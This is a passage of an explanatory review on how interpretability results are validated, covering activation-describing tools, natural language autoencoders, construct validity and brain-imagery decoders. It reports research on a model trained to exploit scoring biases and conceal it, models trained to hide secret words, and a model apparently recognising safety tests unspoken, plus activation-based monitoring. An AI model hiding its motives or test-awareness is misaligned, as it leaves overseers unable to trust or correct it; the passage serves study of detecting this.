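Scores also depend on which activating passages researchers include. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores for randomly selected text than for a mix that included the most strongly activating passages. The features still beat the baselines on random text, so those passages had inflated the scores but did not account for the features' advantage.

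### Features of random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high score shows that a network has learned the concept in the description. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made versions with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and used Llama 3.1 70B both to write the descriptions and to judge them.

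The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but for the smallest models, the random versions did worse. As a control, the researchers ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never produced the same input twice. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the judge wasn't approving every description.

A random network can score well because it still processes the same word consistently. For example, one feature from an untrained network responded to the word "papers", and its description correctly named that word. But the feature came from the input text and the network's basic structure, not from training.

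The researchers looked for a measure that would separate the two cases. They calculated what share $p_t$ of a feature's activation fell on each distinct token $t$, and from this the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate descriptions. Entropy was also high for the noise control, so it isn't a measure of quality on its own.

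Heap and colleagues criticise average description scores, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, descriptions of a trained network's features scored only slightly higher than descriptions of a random network's, which gives their criticism some support. But the trained network did significantly better on most tests that use known labels, such as whether a few features are enough to identify a known property of the text. One labelled test favoured the random network, though according to the paper, the test's baseline may make that comparison misleading.

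### What the input text already gives away

Newer tools have a language model describe an activation directly, without using features. An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a description can be correct without telling a reader of that text anything new. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information that researchers can get by inspecting the model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

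The researchers tested two methods on questions with known answers, such as which currency a country uses. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a language model to answer questions about all the activations from one layer. Patchscopes needs no such training and inserts a single activation into a model as it processes a prompt. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of question.

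| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes came last, even though it produced one output for each layer where it could insert the activation and counted as correct if any of those outputs contained the answer.

The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstructed text. This method also averaged 64%. LIT did significantly better on two of the six kinds of question, both about athletes, so it may have used information beyond the reconstructed text there. On the other four, a tool could get the same results by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

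These questions could not reveal much privileged information, because the models could already answer many of them. So Li and colleagues also set up cases in which the describing model and the target model had learned different facts. When the describing model had learned facts that the target had not, it used them to make up answers. For example, if the target has learned that Alice comes from Peru and the describing model has learned that she comes from Norway, a description of the target's activation that mentions Norway reflects what the describing model learned, not what the target learned.

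Developers of these tools largely accept the criticism. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vagueness, invented details and answers drawn from reconstructed text among the reasons such tools are hard to evaluate. It proposes better training data and activations from several layers and positions as partial solutions.

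### Turning the text back into an activation

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that tests its own descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces an activation $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair when $\hat h$ is close to $h$. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

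$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A pair that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high FVE doesn't mean the descriptions are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the measure compares lists of numbers, not claims. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "rabbit" meant something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

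The verbaliser could also raise its score by quoting the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much copied text could contribute to the score with Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbaliser that received activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text. The standard version, which receives one activation, repeated about three. Copying can evidently account for most of a good FVE, so reports of the score should include this text-only baseline.

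The descriptions also contain many false statements. According to one, the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in it. The description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to be a way of checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while FVE rose.

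These checks cover only the descriptions' claims about the input, because anyone can compare those with the input text. They can't establish whether claims about the model's plans or motives are equally unreliable.

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding the verbaliser for true statements and penalising it for false ones. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims, apparently by making the verbaliser vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the standard verbaliser named the wrong universities, while the one trained with the reward described an "Academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only briefly at the end of training improved accuracy with much less loss of detail.

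### Finding what the model doesn't report

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests. They use the tests to compare autoencoders with each other, not to show that the descriptions contain privileged information.

Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original method, designed a test that comes closer to showing this. They collected blog posts, old books and English essays, and removed any that stated or directly implied the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's first language. They then asked Qwen3-8B for that information, once from the text and once from descriptions of the model's own activations as it read the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question.

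This result answers the text-only objection for Qwen3-8B, but it doesn't show that the information was missing from the text, because the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone than Qwen did from the descriptions. Qwen also received many sampled descriptions of each document, and the verbaliser may have learned in training to guess a writer's background. A useful control would be to train another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions from the text instead of from activations.

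A verbaliser is less likely to succeed by guessing when the model it describes has been trained to keep a secret. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word, such as "moon" or "ship". They had the verbaliser describe one activation from the point where the model was about to answer, and a judge made three guesses at the word from the description. The verbaliser was made from the original Qwen, which had not learned the secrets, so it could produce the right word from its own memory only by luck. The verbaliser recovered some words more reliably from early layers than from the layer it was trained on.

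Anthropic's researchers tested the descriptions on a model with a more elaborate secret. Other researchers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about these biases from documents about an invented Oxford study. An AI agent then tried to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour, which included adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The agent could not search the model's training data in either case.

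That is a clear gain, though the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. It is weaker evidence that the verbaliser read the motive from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held information about the invented study. As in Li's experiment, the words could have come from the describing model's memory. However, verbalisers trained on a later layer presumably started with the same knowledge but named only individual biases, not the scoring systems behind them, which counts against memory being the whole explanation.

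Researchers could separate the two sources by running the altered model's verbaliser on activations from the original Haiku, using the same prompts. If the verbaliser still mentioned the Oxford study, the words would have to come from its own weights. Researchers could also run the original model's verbaliser on the altered model's activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that verbalisers lose little FVE when applied to lightly retrained versions of their original model, so this second test should be practical if the retraining was light enough.

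### Editing the description and changing the model

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. To test this, the researchers:

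1. edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house";
2. turned the original and edited descriptions into activations;
3. subtracted the first activation from the second to get a direction $\Delta$;
4. added this direction to the model's real activation, $h \rightarrow h + \alpha\|h\|\,\Delta/\|\Delta\|$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength;
5. let the model finish the couplet.

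When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked about half the time, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the one made from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might have made that word more likely without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction. This is better evidence that the description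 captured something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers note that it doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. These signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use. They generally became rarer or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and they rose or fell when the researchers changed the model's internal representation of being tested. The last result is the most useful because the other two comparisons also change the text. A verbaliser could recognise a familiar benchmark question from the text it decodes, even if the target model did not represent being tested internally.

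The measure counts a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions contains a sign that the model believes it is in a test. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of just 1% per description would flag $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%, of transcripts by chance. The real rate must be far lower, because Anthropic reports signs in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, the percentages are suitable only for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

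Descriptions have been less useful for working out why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether a judge could tell from the descriptions when the hint had caused a wrong answer. After the early stages, neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised the judge's score. They cite another 2026 experiment in which several such tools, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

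The descriptions improved on every test over the first 100 training steps. With more training, their scores for the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer declined, even as the reconstruction kept improving. Researchers therefore can't use the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training.

### Use in monitoring

Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders to examine new models before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Natural language autoencoders need a lot of compute for this, since the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. In May 2026, Anthropic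 considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

A monitor can be useful even if many of its descriptions are wrong, because an alarm only has to start a closer investigation. But serious misbehaviour is rare, so most alarms may be false. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain such misbehaviour, and a monitor catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 50 real ones, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

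### Text and image priors

A diffusion model that adds a wetsuit and a verbaliser that adds a white jacket make the same kind of mistake. But a verbaliser can be vague and write "some kind of water sport" when the activation contains nothing more precise, while a diffusion model has to draw a particular person on a particular board. Researchers can also check a description one claim at a time.

The verbaliser's prior has two sources that have no counterpart in brain decoding. A verbaliser copied from its target starts with everything the target has learned, whereas a diffusion model doesn't share the participant's memories. The verbaliser also learns from examples what a description should look like. For the Claude versions, another language model wrote these examples by reading a text and imagining what a model would be thinking about at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge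 that this introduces unknown biases. A description that sounds like a train of thought may get that style from its training examples.

The reconstruction score resembles the brain correlation score, since both involve converting the output back into internal activity and comparing it with the original. Both can be computed without a person reading the output or a known right answer. The comparison is cleaner for the AI model because its activations contain no scanner noise. But the verbaliser is optimised for the reconstruction score and trained alongside the reconstructor, whereas a brain encoding model can be trained separately from the decoder it tests. A reconstructor never trained with that verbaliser would give a more independent score.

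Researchers can use an activation from another passage as a null input, just as they swap recordings between trials to measure neural dependence. Both passages should be on the same subject, because an activation from a recipe would be too easy to tell apart from one about surfing. Researchers should instead describe activations from two passages about surfing and ask a judge to match each description with its passage. The errors about Korean history suggest that matching would be hard, because a description that gets the subject right but the source wrong could fit either passage.

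## Deciding what the results allow one to claim

Suppose a decoder's pictures of imagined scenes, such as a surfer on a wave, get high marks from raters and a high CLIP score, but do almost as well when researchers swap in a recording made while the person imagined a different surfer. Averaging these results would be meaningless because they test different claims. Researchers have to work out which claims the results support. Psychologists have dealt with this problem since the 1950s, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety.

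### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to validate a test of an attribute that cannot be observed directly, when no observable standard is good enough to check the test against. They call such an attribute a construct. In their example, a test supposedly measures how prone people are to anxiety, and its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. But the test might instead measure ambition, since ambitious students might sweat at this news too. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

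The evidence comes from how well the whole pattern of results fits what a theory of anxiety predicts, since none of these measures is the ground truth. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations.

A simple network for the imagined surfer would include several predictions. The reconstruction should resemble the memorised photograph more than other photographs. It should turn round when the participant imagines the surfer facing the other way, and stay the same when a different letter is used as the cue. The memorised photograph is then one of several sources of evidence, and better evidence could outweigh it. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of touch, but now they trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree.

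Cronbach and Meehl offer three possible explanations for a failed prediction. If the surfer doesn't turn round, the decoder may be unable to recover direction, the theory that imagining resembles seeing may be wrong, or the experiment may have failed because the participant didn't follow the instruction. Researchers can revise the theory to fit the result, but then they need new data to test the revision.

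Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, say that different measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different things should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). To check both, researchers measure at least two attributes with at least two methods. In one animal experiment that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with another apparatus correlated at only 0.48. The scores therefore depended more on the apparatus than on whether it was measuring hunger or thirst.

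The same check works for reconstructions. In this invented example, each of 100 reconstructions has raters' scores and automatic scores for how well it matches its target in subject and in layout. The table shows the correlations.

| | Subject, raters | Layout, raters | Subject, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, raters | 0.70 | | |
| Subject, automatic | 0.55 | 0.40 | |
| Layout, automatic | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

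The two measures of subject correlate at 0.55, more strongly than either correlates with the other method's measure of layout. The two measures of layout correlate at only 0.30, which is weaker than the correlation between the raters' layout judgements and the automatic score for subject (0.40). The 0.70 correlation suggests that raters who recognise the subject also tend to give high marks for layout. The researchers have reasonable evidence that they are measuring subject, but not that they are measuring layout.

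### When the measures disagree

Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when the methods are independent. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. Using CLIP to score a picture built from CLIP features is therefore closer to repeating a measurement than to checking it independently.

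When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest that both may be inadequate, that one may measure something else, or that the attribute may not be a single thing. Shirakawa and colleagues built pictures from CLIP features, and these pictures scored well with CLIP but not with pixel correlation. All three explanations are plausible here. The CLIP score was circular because the pictures were built from CLIP features, pixel correlation can miss a resemblance, and a picture can match its target in meaning but not in layout.

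Null inputs test discriminant validity, since the score should fall when the recording belongs to a different picture. But such a test can rule out only the alternatives it includes. Campbell and Fiske point out that social poise is easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but that researchers should also distinguish it from leadership. A decoder that can distinguish a surfer from a plate of doughnuts may still fail to distinguish one surfer from another.

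Measures of explanations can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues cite an experiment that used reliability tests from psychology to evaluate measures of saliency maps and found that the measures don't assess the same kind of faithfulness.

Having a theory of validation doesn't ensure that researchers apply it, even in psychology. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

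### Graded claims about a reconstruction

Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea to machine learning. Researchers should state the assumptions their conclusion depends on, give evidence for and against those assumptions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For a picture reconstructed from a brain recording of someone imagining something, the possible conclusions range from very weak to very strong.

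| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The output looks realistic | Raters find it natural | The generator may produce equally realistic pictures from noise |
| It matches the cue | Raters, or a score that played no part in making it, find it closer to the memorised picture than to others | The researchers may have picked the best of several outputs, or the subject may be a common one |
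| It depends on this trial | The score falls when another trial's recording replaces the right one and nothing else changes | The recording may supply only the category, or the brain's response to the cue |
| It carries detail within a category | The score also falls with a recording for another picture of the same category | The generator may still have invented the details that people notice |
| It shows what was experienced | The output follows an independent report of the experience, even where this differs from the cue | The report may be wrong or incomplete |

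A decoder's results can support a later claim without supporting every earlier one. For example, raters recognised the rough shapes in Shen's reconstructions, although the shapes did not look realistic. Similarly, even a perfect reconstruction of what a participant imagined would not match the cue if the participant had imagined the wrong picture.

For imagined scenes, the published evidence for MIRAGE supports the third claim, because raters preferred its reconstruction to one made from another trial's recording. The fourth claim remains untested because the dataset has only one surfer. The best evidence for the fifth comes from the experiments on attention and illusions, in which people were looking at pictures rather than imagining them.

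A claim should also say in what respect the picture matches. Zhang and colleagues calculate how much of a decoder's above-chance performance remains when people imagine pictures instead of seeing them:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{imagined}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{chance}}}{\mathcal{E}_{\text{seen}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{chance}}}.$$

MIRAGE keeps 83% of its above-chance accuracy with raters but only 47% of its pixel correlation. The claim that the picture matches the cue is therefore much better supported for whatever raters recognise than for the exact arrangement of light and dark.

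### Graded claims about an explanation

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The explanation is convincing | People rate it highly |
| It helps people predict the model | They predict better with it than with no explanation or with one for another input |
| It describes something present in the model | It predicts, on new inputs, when that part of the model is active |
| That part affects the output | Changing it changes the output as the explanation predicts, and more than a similar change elsewhere does |
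| The explanation is faithful | The evidence also rules out other accounts of how the model produced the output |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests to show which claims different results support. If researchers can predict refusals from the activations in one layer, they can claim that the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use that information. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that the change has this effect on the prompts they tested. They still can't claim that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work on new kinds of prompts.

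*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes scores for whether a part of a model is necessary and whether it is sufficient for a behaviour. The necessity score is the share of performance lost when researchers replace the part's activations with reference values:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the part replaced}}{\text{normal performance}}.$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 27%, the score is 0.70. The score needs careful interpretation because it doesn't subtract chance accuracy. On a two-choice task, random guessing still gives 50% accuracy, so a part the model can't do without would score only 0.44 if accuracy started at 90%.

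Even a successful intervention can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's activations along the direction that seemed to represent a feature, and the behaviour changed as expected. But a change at right angles to that direction had the same effect, so the result didn't show that the model relied on the supposed feature.

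Lin and Liu want papers to state their causal claims, list the assumptions behind them, test at least one and explain what would follow if the assumptions were false. They found no section dedicated to such assumptions in any of ten interpretability papers. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions needed, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so they could hardly have found one.

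Some uses don't need the strongest claim. An engineer who wants to stop a model from refusing harmless requests may only need to know that a change works on the prompts users send. That evidence wouldn't be enough to explain to a user why the model refused their particular request.

### A checklist for imagery studies

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed ten things that imagery studies should report, and checked ten published studies against the list. The table shows how many studies reported each item in a form others could check, reported it partly, or didn't report it. The last column gives the number of studies for which the item didn't apply or the published table has no entry.

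| Item | What to report | Fully | Partly | No | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null input | Drop in score with another trial's recording, including one from the same category | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| New categories | Results for categories left out of training | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two kinds of score | Visual detail and meaning separately, with the rule for distractors | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Vividness | How the score varies with vividness | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
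| Generator recovery | What the generator returns when given a picture's true features | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Training and test structure | How the pictures cluster and how far the two sets overlap | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Selection | Number of outputs and the rule for choosing among them | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Separate episodes | No imagery episode in both training and test data | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type of imagery | Whether participants held, recalled or made up the picture | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
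| Eye state | Whether eyes were open or closed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Some items address problems specific to brain recordings. Signals drift slowly during a session, so a decoder can appear to recognise a picture when it is only detecting when the signal was recorded. In an early EEG dataset, each category had its own block of trials, and accuracy fell to chance when other researchers mixed the categories in rapid succession. Whether the eyes are open or closed matters for EEG because closing them strengthens the alpha rhythm, which also carries information about imagined pictures.

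None of the ten studies reported every applicable item in a form that readers could check. None reported the generator recovery check or the structure shared by the training and test sets, although researchers could still calculate both from existing material.

The checklist is the authors' own proposal, not an established standard. They fixed the first four items before the trial and added the other six during it, so they partly shaped the list around the studies they were scoring. They scored each study once and didn't measure whether a second person would agree. The results describe the studies' reporting, not their quality, and several of the studies came out before anyone had raised some of these concerns.

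A study could report all ten items and still claim too much. Cronbach and Meehl ask test developers to state what interpretation they propose, how well they think the evidence supports it, and why. The checklist mostly covers the evidence, so adding the exact claim as an eleventh item would let readers compare the claim with the evidence.

### A worked case

In this invented study, six people memorise 60 photographs, five in each of 12 categories such as surfing, and later imagine them in the scanner. The researchers train the decoder only on recordings of people viewing other photographs. The decoder produces one picture per photograph from averaged recordings, and every distractor is also one of its reconstructions. Guessing would give 50% on each test.

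| Test | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, distractor from any other photograph | 86% | 81–91% |
| CLIP identification, same distractors | 91% | 87–95% |
| Raters, distractor from the same category | 54% | 49–59% |
| Raters, same category, while participants look at the photographs | 72% | 66–78% |
| Raters, same category, generator given the true features | 93% | 90–96% |

The raters' 86% accuracy shows that the pictures match the cue and depend on the trial. The CLIP score adds little evidence, because the generator uses CLIP features and a decoder that recovered only the category could score up to 96.6% on this set. When the distractor came from the same category, raters did barely better than guessing. The interval for that result includes both 50% and 59%, so the decoder may recover a little detail beyond the category, but this study was too small to confirm it.

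The last two rows help explain the weak result. The generator can draw the differences between surfers when it gets the right features, and the translator recovers some of those differences when people look at the photographs. So the detail must be missing because the imagery signal is weaker or different, or because people imagined something other than the memorised photographs. After each trial, the researchers could ask participants which of the five surfers they had pictured. If participants often picked the wrong one, the experiment would have used the wrong target on those trials.

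The claim that survives is:

> The decoder produced pictures from averaged recordings of six people imagining memorised photographs. Raters could usually recognise from these pictures which of 12 kinds of scene the person had been asked to imagine. We found no reliable evidence that the pictures distinguished between photographs of the same kind of scene, and we did not test whether they resembled what people experienced.

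A headline that the decoder "shows what people imagine" would go well beyond this.

Similar treatment is needed for a hypothetical method that writes a sentence explaining why a classifier labeled a photograph "surfer", usually citing the foam. People rate the sentences six out of seven on average. They correctly predict the classifier's answers to edited photographs 60% of the time without a sentence, 75% with the sentence written for the original photograph, and 74% with one from another surfer photograph. Replacing the foam with calm water lowers the average probability of "surfer" from 0.90 to 0.55, while an equally large edit to the sky lowers it only to 0.88.

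The researchers can claim that, in these photographs, the label depends partly on foam, and that knowing this helps people predict the classifier. They can't claim that each sentence gives the reason for the label on its own photograph, because a sentence about another photograph helped almost as much. To claim that, they would have to test whether removing the foam has a larger effect when the sentence cites foam than when it cites the board.

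### Patients and courts

Some of the brain-injured patients whom Kneeland and colleagues hope to help may not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues warn that such patients could be wrongly judged either aware or unaware. A family might take a sharp picture of a beach as a sign of awareness when the generator had produced most of it. If no recognisable picture appeared, doctors might conclude that the patient was unaware, although the patient might have little mental imagery or not have heard the instruction.

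In an invented example, 30 of 200 unresponsive patients are aware, and a decoding test is positive for 60% of the aware patients and 10% of the others. The test would be positive for 18 aware patients and 17 unaware ones, and it would miss 12 aware patients. A positive result would be right only about half the time, and withdrawing treatment because of a negative result would be dangerous.

Whether the recording changes with the instruction matters more here than the quality of the picture. Doctors could ask the patient to imagine different things in random order and check whether the decoder can tell the recordings apart. Even that wouldn't settle the question, because the brain may respond to the words of an instruction without the person being aware of them. Cronbach and Meehl argue that nobody should use a test for "terminal decisions" until the evidence for it is available, and that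 until then it can at most suggest possibilities for other evidence to confirm.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reconstructed images are unsuitable as court evidence of memory or intent. The published accuracies come from cooperative people who imagined content chosen in advance, but a suspect may not cooperate, and investigators wouldn't know what the reconstruction should show.

The accused would also find it hard to challenge the picture, because nobody has a record of what they imagined. Decoders can pick up content that people don't consciously picture, so someone could honestly deny having imagined what the decoder produced. Since 2021, Chile's constitution has required protection for brain activity and data derived from it, and Colorado and California treat neural data as sensitive. These privacy rules don't cover how much a court should believe a reconstruction.

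Even an accurate picture would prove little about memory or intent. If the police ask someone about a knife, that person will probably imagine one, whether or not they have ever held one. If the recording carried only the idea of a knife, the generator would still have to supply the details of the blade and handle, and a jury might notice a resemblance to the murder weapon that did not come from the recording.
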